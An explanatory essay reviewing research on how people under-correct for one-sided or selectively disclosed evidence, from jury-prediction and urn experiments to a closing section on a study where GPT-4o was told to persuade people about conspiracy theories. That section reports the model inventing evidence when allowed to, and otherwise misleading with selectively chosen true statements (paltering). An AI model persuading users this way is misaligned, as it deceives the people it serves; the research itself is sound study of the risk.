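In the experiments with numbers and coloured balls, a participant who knew the rule and remembered the missing evidence could calculate the right answer. But people usually learn about disputes from arguments. Someone who hears about a divorce from the husband knows that the wife would tell the story differently, but can't calculate how much to allow for that. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) tested how well people make this allowance when they know they have heard only one side and have no stake in the outcome.

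### Predicting how a jury would vote

The researchers wrote up six disputes based on real cases: two civil, two criminal and two about child custody. Each had a neutral background paragraph and a short summary of each side's arguments. In one case, a union representative named David Thornton visited a drugstore to talk to employees on the shop floor, as he had always done. The manager told him to see them in a back room during their breaks. The union contract let the store require this, but it had never enforced the rule. Thornton refused, the manager had him arrested, and he sued for false arrest. His side argued that the store had only wanted to intimidate him and never meant to prosecute. The store's side argued that the manager was within his rights under the contract.

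About 140 students at San Jose State University took part. Of these, 34 acted as jurors, reading both sides of every case and voting individually. The others read only the background for two cases, the background and the plaintiff's arguments for another two, and the background and the defendant's arguments for the remaining two. Everyone, including the jurors, guessed how many out of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff (which here includes the prosecution in criminal cases and the mother in custody cases). They also gave a range that they were 90 per cent sure contained the true number, so a narrower range meant more confidence.

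Brenner and colleagues made the missing side hard to overlook. They told participants repeatedly that the jurors had read both sides, and explained that they had assigned the reading material at random. They also kept the arguments predictable and, by their account, free of new facts. The last point is nearly true of Thornton's case, although the arguments add small details, such as why the store had changed its policy.

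| | Background only | Plaintiff's side only | Defendant's side only | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted votes for the plaintiff, out of 20 | 10.3 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 11.3 |
| Width of the 90 per cent range, in votes | 10.8 | 10.5 | 10.3 | 11.1 |
| Average size of error, in percentage points | 21 | 22 | 18 | 18 |

Participants predicted 2.8 more votes for the plaintiff after reading the plaintiff's arguments than after reading the defendant's, and in all six cases their guesses leaned towards the side they had read. In a single case, this could be reasonable, because that side's arguments might be better than the reader expected. But a reader with sensible expectations should find arguments worse than expected about as often as better, so their guesses shouldn't consistently lean towards the side they read.

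The gap ranged from 0.5 to 5.9 votes across the six cases. Brenner and colleagues report that it was largest when both sides had strong and equally persuasive arguments. This makes sense, since readers need to adjust more when the missing reply is strong, but six cases are too few to establish a pattern.

The evidence that one-sided readers were less accurate is weaker than the evidence that they were biased. People who read only the plaintiff's side made larger errors than people who read both sides, but people who read only the defendant's side did not. This was partly luck, because people who read both sides overestimated the plaintiff's share of the jurors' votes, which was slightly less than half. Reading only the defendant's arguments lowered people's estimates and so brought them closer to the actual share.

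People who read one side should have been less confident than those who read both, because they had to guess at the missing arguments as well as the jurors' reaction to them. Yet their ranges were slightly narrower, averaging 10.4 votes compared with 11.1. They also grew more confident from case to case, while the jurors grew less confident. Brenner and colleagues suggest that people feel confident when their information is consistent, and one side's case is more consistent than two opposing ones. Voting doesn't seem to have made the jurors more hesitant. In a separate test with 54 Stanford students who all read both sides, those who voted before predicting gave ranges just as wide, on average, as those who didn't vote.

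The researchers then tested longer, spoken arguments by showing 203 students videos of actors playing the lawyers in the two civil cases, each speaking for nearly four minutes. Students who saw only the plaintiff's lawyer predicted 12.6 votes for the plaintiff, those who saw only the defendant's lawyer predicted 7.7, and those who saw both predicted 9.9. Students who saw one side were again a little more confident, with ranges 7.9 votes wide compared with 8.6 for those who saw both, but the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

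The gap of 4.9 votes was larger than in the first experiment, but speech may have had little to do with the increase. The same two cases had already produced an average gap of 3.6 votes in writing, and they produced an even larger gap when a later group read them at Stanford.

### Asking about the other side

In that last experiment, 149 students read one side of each civil case. Half only made their predictions. The others first rated how strong they expected the other side's arguments to be compared with the ones they had read, on a five-point scale from "much weaker" to "much stronger".

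Answering this question cut the gap from 7.1 votes to 2.7. In one case, students who hadn't answered it predicted 15.7 votes for the plaintiff after reading the plaintiff's side and 5.9 after reading the defendant's. Those who had answered it predicted 13.9 and 10.1.

On average, students expected the missing side to be only slightly weaker than the one they had read. Brenner and colleagues therefore conclude that people go wrong mainly because they fail to consider the other side carefully, rather than because they underrate it. Support theory, which Tversky and Koehler had published in 1994, offers one way to describe this. According to the theory, people judge how likely A is, rather than B, by comparing how much support each has in their minds:

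P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Suppose the plaintiff's arguments give his case a support of 3. If the reader hardly thinks about the defendant's case, it has a support of only 1, and she puts the chance that a juror sides with the plaintiff at 3/4, or 15 votes out of 20. If a question makes her think about the defendant's case without telling her anything new about the dispute, the support for that case rises to 2.5 and her estimate falls to 3/5.5, or about 11 votes.

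The question may also have worked because students wanted to be consistent. A student who had just ticked "equal" might choose a number near ten without thinking of any argument for the other side. Brenner and colleagues report only that the two sets of guesses moved closer together, which doesn't establish that they moved closer to the jurors' actual votes.

They suggest that asking people to write out the missing arguments might reduce the bias further. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) used a similar exercise in *Reasons for Confidence*, a study of overconfidence in which people listed reasons for and against each possible answer before choosing one.

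Most people seem to accept that half the evidence deserves less confidence. When Brenner and colleagues asked the students who had rated the other side, 60 per cent said they would be more confident if they had seen both sides, and only 25 per cent less confident. Participants in the earlier experiments had shown the opposite pattern when they set their ranges.

All four experiments used American students who received course credit, and the same team wrote all of the cases. Enke's experiment gives the findings some indirect support, because its participants earned money for accuracy and still made a similar mistake, and a hint also reduced that mistake.

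### Causes left off a list

People can also neglect possibilities that nobody has mentioned. Engineers use charts called fault trees to sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice missing branches, using a chart of reasons why a car might not start. The full chart had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine, mischief and "all other problems". Students estimated how many out of every 100 starting failures came from each branch.

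Other students saw a chart with three of the named branches removed. The missing causes belonged under "all other problems", so that branch should have gained the share those causes received on the full chart. The same researchers report the results in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, shows how much of the removed branches' share people moved to "all other problems".

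| Who estimated | Branches removed | "Other" on the full chart | "Other" on the shortened chart | "Other" if fully corrected | Missing share moved to "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

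Students moved only a small part of the missing causes' share to "all other problems" and gave the rest to the causes they could see. For example, when the starting system, ignition and mischief were missing, the battery's share rose from 26 to 43 per cent. In a second study, people who saw a shortened chart also thought starting failures of any kind were less likely.

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as other people. But the table shows that the mechanics moved 41 per cent of the missing share, while students who saw the same shortened chart moved 16 per cent. Only 29 mechanics took part, so this comparison is rough. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* similarly reports that people who knew more about a subject were less biased by missing branches but still didn't correct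 for them completely.

Some of this apparent neglect could be reasonable trust. The instructions called the listed causes "major deficiencies", so a student who knew little about cars might have inferred that anything left off the chart was minor. This explanation works less well for mechanics, who could draw on their own experience. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, accepted that people underestimate the "all other" branch and tried to find out why. They varied the cover story's credibility, and separately examined which causes people could think of themselves, to distinguish misplaced trust from a failure to think of the missing causes.

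### A case that people know is unusual

In *Insensitivity to Sample Bias* (1980), Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett tested whether it helps to tell people that evidence is unrepresentative, rather than leave them to notice. They gave people a story about a woman on welfare. According to Changing Minds' *Biased sampling*, a popular summary, they told some readers that she was typical of people on welfare, told others that she was atypical, and told a third group neither. Macmillan's *The Persuasive Power of Anecdotes*, a textbook summary, reports that the story made people's attitudes towards welfare less positive whether they thought she was typical or atypical.

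An unusual case can still inform readers who didn't know such cases existed, but it should count for much less than a typical one. Readers may have failed to discount it partly because learning that a woman is atypical didn't tell them what typical recipients are like. Similarly, the students in Valencia knew that some draws were missing, but not which ones. The experiment also measured attitudes, not estimates of how common such cases are. A reader angered by one case may think worse of the welfare system without believing that such cases are common, so this experiment is less direct evidence of selection neglect than the jury predictions are.

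### How arguments differ from samples

A listener can partly judge an argument by itself, whereas what Enke's participants could infer from seeing a 150 depended entirely on how the computer had chosen it. The store's point that the contract allowed the manager to send Thornton to the back room is equally sound whether it comes from the store's lawyer or a neutral observer, and a reader can check it against the background. Selection can't make an invalid argument valid, but it can hide considerations that a listener needs to weigh against the argument. Even if the contract gave the manager the right to set the rule, he may still have had Thornton arrested in order to harass him.

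Listeners can also think of objections themselves. Anyone who had read about Thornton's arrest could have drafted most of the store's reply, whereas a receiver who faces a blank screen can't deduce the exact number behind it unless she knows how senders behave. People should therefore find it easier to correct for one-sided arguments than for one-sided samples. This advantage shrinks with specialised subjects, because a listener who knows nothing about medicine can't think of the objection a doctor would raise.

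The arguments contained almost no new facts, but they still had an effect because most readers notice only some of what the background implies. Someone who had already worked out all the implications would have learned nothing from the arguments. An argument draws readers' attention to the implications that help one side, so an advocate can mislead people who already have all the facts by choosing which ones they think about. The same could happen with moral arguments, where the listener may already know every relevant fact.

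Listeners can also learn something about what an advocate left out from the quality of what she said. An advocate usually presents her best points, so if they are weak, the ones she omitted are probably weaker still. By the same reasoning, a listener who expected a strong reply from the other side and hears a weak one has good reason to become more confident in the original case, as long as the reply was the best available. McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002), in *When negative evidence increases confidence*, studied such changes in confidence in four experiments on people who heard both sides of a dispute. A speaker who chooses both the arguments and the objections can exploit this reasoning by including only the weakest objections, which also makes a one-sided account look balanced.

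## Choosing which true evidence to show: the Farina experiment

Readers who heard only David Thornton's side of his dispute leaned towards him, but nobody can say exactly how far they should have leaned. Enke's participants had a correct answer, but a computer chose which numbers they saw. Farina and colleagues had a person with something to gain choose the evidence, and anyone who knew how she chose it could calculate the correct response. They also compared concealment and selection within a single game.

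### The game

A computer picks a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. Both urns contain balls marked A, B, C or D, in different proportions:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red urn | 45% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Yellow urn | 10% | 20% | 25% | 45% |

The sender sees the urn's colour. She also sees the letters on N balls, which the computer draws from the urn at random, replacing each ball before drawing the next. She may show the receiver up to K of these balls, and she can't change the letters. The receiver then states how likely she thinks it is that the urn is red, from 0 to 1. If *a* is this guess and θ is the truth (1 for red, 0 for yellow), the payoffs in the model are

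sender's payoff = *a*

receiver's payoff = −(*a* − θ)².

The sender wants a high guess whatever the colour, and the receiver does best by stating exactly what she believes. In the laboratory, the sender earned 100 points times the guess, and the receiver's chance of winning 100 points rose with her accuracy.

When N equals K, the sender has room to show every ball, so she can conceal one only by leaving a place empty. When N is larger than K, she can select her best balls and fill every place, leaving no visible gap. Farina and colleagues ran six versions of the experiment, pairing each value of K (1 and 3) with three values of N (K, 10 and 50).

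They recruited 414 undergraduates at Columbia University and New York University in 2023. Each played one version for 30 rounds in a fixed role, with a new randomly drawn partner each round. Everyone knew N and K. After each round, both partners saw the urn's colour, all of the sender's balls, which ones she had shown, the guess and their earnings. The results below come from the last 15 rounds, when people had had time to learn.

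The model builds on Milgrom's salesman, who could report only some of his data. The main difference is that this sender knows something she can't prove. Every letter occurs in both urns, so no set of balls settles the colour, and unraveling can't reveal everything. This also makes some odd equilibria possible. For example, senders might never show anything because receivers would treat any ball at all as a sign of a yellow urn. Farina and colleagues excluded such cases by assuming that receivers respond better to better letters, which was true of 90 per cent of the comparisons in their data. The sender's best strategy is then to show her K best balls. (She may hide a D, but a Bayesian receiver will assume that a missing ball is a D anyway.)

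### What an A is worth

Suppose the sender can show one ball and shows an A. The receiver needs to know how likely the sender was to have an A available. If the urn is red, she has at least one unless all N balls carry other letters, so the probability is 1 − 0.55ᴺ. If the urn is yellow, it is 1 − 0.9ᴺ. The two colours are equally likely, so

P(red, given an A) = (1 − 0.55ᴺ) / [(1 − 0.55ᴺ) + (1 − 0.9ᴺ)].

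With one ball, this is 0.45 / 0.55, or 0.82. With ten balls, a sender with a yellow urn will have an A to show 65 per cent of the time, and the answer falls to 0.60. With 50 balls, she will have an A over 99 per cent of the time, and the answer falls to 0.50, which is what the receiver believed before seeing anything.

The same method gives the correct guess after other messages, if senders always show their best balls:

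| Balls shown | Sender had no others | Sender chose from 10 | Sender chose from 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| A, A, A | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| A, A, B | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.00 |

A naive receiver uses the first column whatever N is. She makes a very large error after seeing three As from 50 balls, because she treats them as near-proof of a red urn when they are almost no evidence for one.

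Selection can also make evidence more informative. A single B drawn at random slightly favours red, but a sender whose best ball out of ten is a B almost certainly has a yellow urn. As N grows, senders with yellow urns can more easily look as if they have red ones, but failing to do so becomes stronger evidence of yellow. With ten balls, the second effect is larger, so a Bayesian receiver learns more from the best three than from three random ones. With 50, nearly every sender can show three As, so the receiver learns little.

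### What senders showed

Farina and colleagues summarised each message as a grade average, counting an A as 4, a B as 3, a C as 2 and a D or a missing ball as 1. Someone who showed K balls at random would average 2.50.

| Version | Places filled | Average grade | Predicted grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ball of 1 | 66% | 2.31 | 2.57 |
| 1 ball of 10 | 100% | 3.63 | 3.83 |
| 1 ball of 50 | 100% | 3.61 | 4.00 |
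| 3 balls of 3 | 63% | 2.27 | 2.52 |
| 3 balls of 10 | 95% | 3.24 | 3.52 |
| 3 balls of 50 | 97% | 3.54 | 3.98 |

When senders had only as many balls as places to fill, they left about a third of the places empty. Hiding every D would account for only part of this, so they also hid some better letters. When they had ten balls or more, they left almost no places empty because they had enough good letters to fill them.

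Most senders behaved roughly as the theory predicts. In the last 15 rounds, 24 per cent followed the predicted strategy every time, and 56 per cent followed it at least 80 per cent of the time.

A minority of senders showed their best balls when the urn was red but held them back when it was yellow, often showing the worst ones instead. Farina and colleagues call these senders "deception averse". They found such a group in every version of the experiment by using a standard algorithm to sort senders into three groups according to how far their messages fell short of the best available ones, measured separately for red and yellow urns. Deception-averse senders made up 9 per cent of senders in the version with three balls of ten and 17 per cent in the version with three of 50.

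These senders earned less because of their scruples. With three balls of 50, they averaged 51 points a round, compared with 65 for senders who followed the predicted strategy. With three of ten, they averaged 32, compared with 60. Nobody in this game could lie, so these senders were giving up earnings to avoid misleading someone with true evidence. They may have disliked deceiving people or just wanted the receiver to do well, since either motive would produce the same choices. Confusion is a poor explanation, because a confused sender would not have behaved so differently for the two colours.

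### The right benchmark for receivers

Receivers who saw an A guessed 0.82 on average when N was 1, which is exactly the theoretical prediction, and 0.64 when N was 50. They understood that an A from a sender with 50 balls means less, but they didn't lower their guesses all the way to 0.50.

Measuring their error from 0.50 would be unfair, however. That figure is correct only if every sender with a yellow urn shows an A whenever she has one, and some refused to. Suppose that 17 per cent of senders never show an A from a yellow urn, while everyone else always shows one if she can. With 50 balls, almost everyone can, so the chance that an A comes from a red urn is about

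1 / (1 + 0.83) = 0.55.

Farina and colleagues therefore compared each guess with how often the urn had been red when senders sent that message. The regression they fitted to these frequencies also implies about 0.55 for an A at N = 50. Receivers who guessed 0.64 were too high by about 0.09, a third of the way from the correct answer to the naive 0.82. At Harvard, the guesses of receivers facing silence without feedback were about 40 per cent of the way from the correct answer to the naive one.

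The same pattern holds for messages in general. For a given grade average, receivers lowered their guesses when N rose, but in most versions by only about two-thirds as much as they should have. They came closest with three balls of ten, where they made four-fifths of the correct adjustment.

### Errors after silence and after selected evidence

The response gaps below are in percentage points. For example, a gap of 10 could mean that receivers guessed 0.60 when the right answer was 0.50. An asterisk marks figures that are not significantly different from zero at the 5 per cent level.

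| Version | All messages | All K places filled | Nothing shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ball of 1 | 6.6 | 5.0 | 9.9 |
| 3 balls of 3 | 5.2 | −3.3* | 14.6 |
| 1 ball of 10 | 11.7 | 11.6 | too few cases |
| 1 ball of 50 | 10.0 | 10.1 | too few cases |
| 3 balls of 10 | 5.3* | 4.7* | too few cases |
| 3 balls of 50 | 12.1 | 11.3 | too few cases |

Receivers did best when the sender had shown all her evidence. They were clearly too optimistic after silence, and about equally so after selected evidence. The two errors were statistically indistinguishable in all but one comparison, where receivers did better with three balls selected from ten than with silence from senders who held three, although that silence occurred only 39 times. The results therefore don't support the idea that selection is harder to allow for than silence because nothing is visibly missing.

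Selection still caused more error overall, because receivers encountered it far more often. In the version with one ball of one, senders stayed silent in 168 of 495 rounds. Receivers made the larger error in those rounds and the smaller one in the rest, so their average error was 6.6 points. In the version with one ball of ten, senders showed a ball in 509 of 510 rounds, so receivers made the larger error nearly every time.

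This argument is weaker for three balls of ten, where the overall gap was the same as for three of three. Farina and colleagues do find that the gap rises by about 6 points when they compare messages with the same grade average. That adjustment is reasonable, because receivers make smaller errors after high grades, and senders with more balls show higher grades. So in this version, selection made receivers worse at interpreting a given message but did not increase their average error.

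Farina and colleagues think both kinds of error could have one cause, which is that a fixed share of receivers are naive while the rest reason correctly. This explains why both errors occur and why both are optimistic, but it explains their relative size less well. If every receiver were naive and every sender followed the predicted strategy, the average gap would be roughly 27 points when senders showed one ball of ten and 38 when they showed three. The actual gaps were 12 and 5. Perhaps even someone who would accept a lone A becomes suspicious on seeing a B among three balls from a sender who had ten, but the experiment didn't test this.

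These errors persisted even though receivers had seen the urn's colour and every hidden ball after each of at least 15 earlier rounds. In the Harvard game, similar feedback had almost closed the gap by the last third of a 45-round session. Part of the reason may be that receivers can learn less from a single round of the Farina experiment. A receiver at Harvard who guessed 3 and then saw a 1 knew she had been too trusting, whereas someone who guesses 0.64 and then sees a yellow urn may just have been unlucky.

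### How much information got through

Farina and colleagues measured the information receivers gained as the correlation between the urn's colour and the guess. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect knowledge, and 0 would mean the guesses had no connection with the colour. They also calculated the correlation a Bayesian receiver would have achieved with the messages senders sent, which separates the effect of senders' choices from that of receivers' mistakes.

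| Version | Predicted by theory | Actual messages, Bayesian receiver | Actual messages, actual receivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ball of 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 1 ball of 10 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 1 ball of 50 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 balls of 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 3 balls of 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 3 balls of 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

When senders could show three balls, the correlation between receivers' guesses and the colour was 0.59 if senders had three balls to choose from, and 0.15 if they had 50. The share of the variation in colour that the guesses account for (the square of the correlation) fell from 35 per cent to 2 per cent. Every ball that receivers saw was genuine in both versions.

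Most of that loss would have happened even if receivers had reasoned perfectly, since a Bayesian receiver's correlation also falls, from 0.73 to 0.39.

Deception-averse senders preserved much of the remaining information. When senders show one ball of 50, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.06, because nearly all of them should show an A. The messages could have supported a correlation of 0.38, because an A from a deception-averse sender is strong evidence of a red urn. Earlier disclosure experiments had mostly found that senders communicate too little, but the theory predicts full disclosure in those games, so senders could not communicate more than predicted.

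### Requiring disclosure, or making room for more

Governments usually respond to concealment by making disclosure compulsory. In this game, such a rule would require the sender to fill all K places, which would change almost nothing when N is 10 or 50 because senders already fill nearly all of them. A company that has 50 customer reviews and must publish three will publish its three best.

The rule has more effect when N equals K, but Farina and colleagues estimate that the benefit is small even then. The rule helps receivers by stopping senders from hiding low letters. But it also forces a deception-averse sender who draws an A from a yellow urn to show it, when she would otherwise have withheld it to avoid giving the wrong impression. If all receivers were Bayesian, the second effect would slightly outweigh the first, and compulsory disclosure would lower the correlation from 0.46 to 0.44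 with one ball and from 0.73 to 0.69 with three.

Real receivers might gain more from compulsory disclosure, because they interpret unselected evidence better than silence. Farina and colleagues simulated this for the version in which senders could show one ball out of one, using the mixture of senders they had observed. The correlation stayed at 0.32 if receivers responded to each message as before, and rose to 0.34 if their average response to each message became correct. The result depends on the share of deception-averse senders, who made up 18 per cent of that version, so compulsory disclosure would look better in a market where fewer sellers were averse to deception.

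Selection is harder to regulate than concealment. An inspector can see that a hygiene card is missing from a restaurant window, but to prove that someone has selected evidence, she needs access to the full pool or a long record of one-sided reports. Farina and colleagues discuss some indirect approaches:

- A regulator or employer can specify which items the sender must provide, which leaves her fewer to choose from. This may backfire, because some selection is informative. Going from ten balls to three would have lowered a Bayesian receiver's correlation from 0.82 to 0.73.
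- She can require more items, such as two letters of recommendation where one was enough before. In theory this always helps a Bayesian receiver. It helped real receivers a great deal when senders held ten balls, where going from one ball to three raised the correlation from 0.26 to 0.62.
- If receivers don't have time to read more, she can require a summary of the whole pool, as nutrition labels do. Every summary leaves something out, and someone has to check that it is accurate.

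Farina and colleagues don't recommend any one of these, and they warn that each could backfire. They write that showing more items always benefits the receiver in both their theory and their data, although it could do harm if receivers have too little attention. The benefit is clear in the data only for the smaller pool of ten balls. With 50 balls, showing three instead of one left a Bayesian receiver no better off in practice (0.39 against 0.38), and actual receivers' correlation fell from 0.23 to 0.15, though that fall was not statistically significant. Still, these results don't support the idea that three hand-picked items from a very large pool will inform people better than one, and three As are far more impressive than one to anyone who takes them at face value.

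### Conditions that favoured the receiver

Receivers outside the laboratory usually know much less than these students did. Farina and colleagues announced N so that they could attribute errors to people's reasoning rather than to wrong beliefs about the size of the pool. Someone reading a newspaper, or listening to one side of a moral question, can't count the items that were left out. A receiver who believes that the sender had ten balls when she had 50 will guess 0.60 after an A instead of the theoretical 0.50, even if her reasoning is perfect. Farina and colleagues show that their main predictions still hold in a simple version of the model where only the sender knows N, but they didn't test this in the laboratory. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) analyses a related case, in which a sender carries out one experiment publicly and can then run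 more in private and choose which results to report.

Receivers also knew what the sender wanted, and her aim never changed. An adviser whose motives are unclear, or who sometimes shares the listener's interests, would be harder to discount correctly. The participants were students at two selective universities, playing for about a dollar a round. Higher stakes might make people more careful, and people with less practice at probability might do worse.

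The results don't seem to depend on the details of the urns. Farina and colleagues report very similar conclusions from a second design with more than two possible states and only two kinds of evidence. Their article also includes an experiment from *Selective disclosure*, by Ispano, a co-author. Senders in that experiment chose evidence selectively but imperfectly, and withheld some that was favourable.

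### A robot that picks the evidence

A receiver may also guess too high because she isn't sure how senders behave, or because she doesn't want to cost another person money. Degan, Li and Xie addressed both possibilities in *An experimental investigation of persuasion through selective disclosure of evidence* (2023) by having some participants face a robot persuader. Their earlier version of the work, *Persuasion Bias in Science* (2019), gives the details.

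Each round had two bins, each equally likely to be red or blue. A red bin was worth 50 points and a blue one nothing. The persuader chose one bin for the computer to open. The decision-maker saw its colour and then either accepted the project, which was worth the value of both bins, or kept a fixed sum of 10, 40 or 70 points. The persuader earned 100 points if the decision-maker accepted. In the first 30 rounds, the persuader chose without knowing either bin's colour. In the next 30, he privately learned one bin's colour first, so he could have that bin opened if it was red and try the other if it was blue.

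His knowledge changes what the open bin means. If he chooses blindly, a red bin implies that the project is worth 75 points on average, and a blue bin implies 25. If he chooses with knowledge, he will show red whenever both bins are red and whenever just one is. These three cases are equally likely, so the average value is

(100 + 50 + 50) / 3 = 67.

The person choosing the evidence will show blue only if both bins are blue and the project is worthless. The decision-maker should therefore stop accepting after red when accepting means giving up 70 points, and after blue when it means giving up 10.

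| | Human, choosing blindly | Human, choosing with knowledge | Robot, choosing blindly | Robot, choosing with knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted after blue, giving up 10 | 60% | 43% | 88% | 37% |
| Accepted after red, giving up 70 | 51% | 46% | 65% | 46% |

The decision-makers who faced the robot knew its strategy, according to slides by Degan, Li and Xie (2018), also titled *Persuasion Bias in Science*. Their acceptance rates fell significantly in both rows once the robot had inside knowledge, while those of people facing humans did not. Knowing the strategy may have helped. But in the rounds with inside knowledge, acceptance rates did not differ significantly between the two groups, and each group had only 18 decision-makers, so the evidence is weak.

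The 37 per cent figure matters most because the robot showed a blue bin only when both were blue, so people who accepted gave up a certain 10 points for nothing. They had read the robot's rule and had no person's feelings to consider. Accepting after blue made more sense against human persuaders, who followed the predicted strategy only 84 per cent of the time. By Degan and colleagues' formula, a project with a blue bin open was then worth about 12 points, slightly more than the 10 points for rejecting it. Against either the robot or people, accepting after red for 70 points was a mistake that lost only a few points on average.

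Decision-makers sometimes did better when the persuader had inside knowledge. Their expected earnings, calculated from both sides' actual choices, rose from 46.2 to 48.2 points when the fixed sum was 10 and from 54.2 to 57.3 when it was 40, but fell from 69.9 to 68.4 when it was 70. A persuader who tries to avoid showing blue but has to show it anyway reveals that the project is worthless, just as a sender with ten balls who can only produce a B reveals a yellow urn. This helps someone who would otherwise be inclined to accept. Someone who needs strong evidence before accepting is worse off, because a red bin is no longer strong evidence.

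## A chatbot told to persuade with accurate claims only

Unlike Degan and colleagues' robot, which could only choose which of two bins to open, a chatbot can choose from everything it has learned about a subject, put the facts in its own words and answer objections. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested how well a chatbot could persuade people when its instructions allowed only accurate claims. Their experiment is the closest so far to a test of a truthful but selective AI adviser, although they designed it to compare true and false beliefs, not to measure selection neglect.

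### Arguing for and against a conspiracy theory

The researchers recruited Americans online and asked each to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Popular choices included the Kennedy assassination and the origins of COVID-19. Participants rated the theory from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and the analysis included only those who answered between 25 and 75. Participants then exchanged up to ten messages with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and rated the theory again. The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue for the theory with a random half of participants and against it with the rest. They introduced it as an AI assistant and explained only afterwards that they were studying persuasion.

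The researchers ran three studies with 2,724 people in total. In the first, they used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards and allowed it to lie and invent evidence. In the second, they gave the standard model similar instructions. In the third, they told the standard model to persuade "without lying or inventing evidence", even if the conspiracy had never happened. A second AI system with internet access then scored the accuracy of each factual claim from 0 to 100.

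| | Study 1: safeguards removed | Study 2: standard model | Study 3: accurate claims only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,092 | 814 | 818 |
| Change in belief, arguing for the theory | +13.7 | +11.9 | +4.8 |
| Change in belief, arguing against it | −12.1 | −12.9 | −11.2 |
| Average accuracy of claims, arguing for | 70 | 77 | 90 |
| Average accuracy of claims, arguing against | 79 | 89 | 91 |

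Without the truthfulness rule, the chatbot moved people, on average, about as far towards a conspiracy theory as away from it. OpenAI's safeguards made no clear difference. But the case against a theory produced more large shifts. In the first study, 16 per cent of people who heard it moved by 40 points or more, compared with 8 per cent of those who heard the case for the theory.

Participants were no more suspicious of the chatbot that promoted the conspiracy theory than of the one that argued against it. In the first study, they rated the two about equally for bias. They gave the promoting chatbot's arguments 4.1 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.8 for the other chatbot's, and said it had given them more new information.

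### What the truthfulness rule changed

The rule cut the effect of arguing for a theory by more than half, from 11.9 points to 4.8, and barely changed the effect of arguing against one.

Part of the fall came from conversations in which the model didn't argue for its assigned side. An automated classifier judged from the model's first reply whether it was trying to persuade the participant in the assigned direction. It was in 99 per cent of conversations when assigned to argue against a theory, but in only 85 per cent when assigned to argue for one. The researchers read 60 of the failures and found that the model had often opened in favour of the theory, then argued against it as it brought in accurate facts. These conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points on average.

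The effect in the remaining conversations follows from these figures. If *x* is the average change when the model did argue for the theory, then

0.854 × *x* − 0.146 × 14.4 = 4.8,

which gives an *x* of about 8.1 points, roughly two-thirds of the standard model's 11.9. On this calculation, the conversations in which the model changed sides or declined account for nearly half of the overall fall. (The paper, which Costello and colleagues released in January 2026, calls the change a 67 per cent reduction. That seems to be a slip, because its own figures imply a reduction of only about a third.)

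Even this comparison isn't quite fair, because the model may have agreed to argue only for theories with more true evidence behind them. To allow for this, the researchers generated the reply the model would have given in each conversation if assigned the other side, and kept only the theories it was willing to argue both for and against. Among these, arguing for a theory moved people 3.2 points less than arguing against it. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 6.1 points, so the advantage for truth could be substantial or close to nothing.

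### Misleading people with true statements

Costello and colleagues attribute the remaining effect to paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. They suggest that the model picked out suggestive facts, left out context, or put true claims side by side in a way that implied something false.

A chatbot could, for example, mislead a reader about the Kennedy assassination by truthfully saying that a committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 1979 that Kennedy was probably killed as the result of a conspiracy. The committee relied heavily on a sound recording, and in 1982 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences found that the recording was no evidence of a second gunman. A reader who hears about the committee but not the panel will probably draw the wrong conclusion. This is selection, like the three good letters out of ten, because nothing in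 the reply indicates that the panel's finding was left out.

The best evidence for paltering comes from the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. In these, arguing for a theory still raised belief by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points in the three studies, so the chatbot evidently didn't need to fill its replies with falsehoods. But the researchers did not assign accuracy at random, and it varied from theory to theory. A theory with some real facts behind it is easier to argue for both accurately and persuasively, so these figures don't show how persuasive a given theory would be if the chatbot dropped its false claims.

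Some evidence from other conversations suggests that misleading statements help persuaders. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which people and language models argued for true or false positions. The odds of success were about 58 per cent higher when the persuader had made misleading statements, after allowing for other features of the conversation. Flattery was more strongly linked to success, and in another analysis it was the only feature that predicted success. The link between misleading statements and success is harder to interpret because judges agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other feature they looked for.

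That disagreement also matters in practice because, as Costello and colleagues point out, a fact-checker can't flag a claim that is technically accurate. Their own accuracy scores don't reflect what the chatbot left out, because the scoring system received each claim separately. "The committee concluded that there was probably a conspiracy" would score well regardless of any omissions.

Paltering may also be harder to undo. After each conversation in which a chatbot argued for a theory, a second chatbot corrected its false claims in detail. In the first study, this lowered belief by 17.7 points and left people more sceptical than at the start. A chatbot that says only true things leaves no false claims to correct, so the second chatbot would have to supply the missing context. That may work just as well, but someone has to work out what was missing.

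### Other explanations for the remaining effect

Paltering is a plausible explanation, but the experiment can't separate it from several others.

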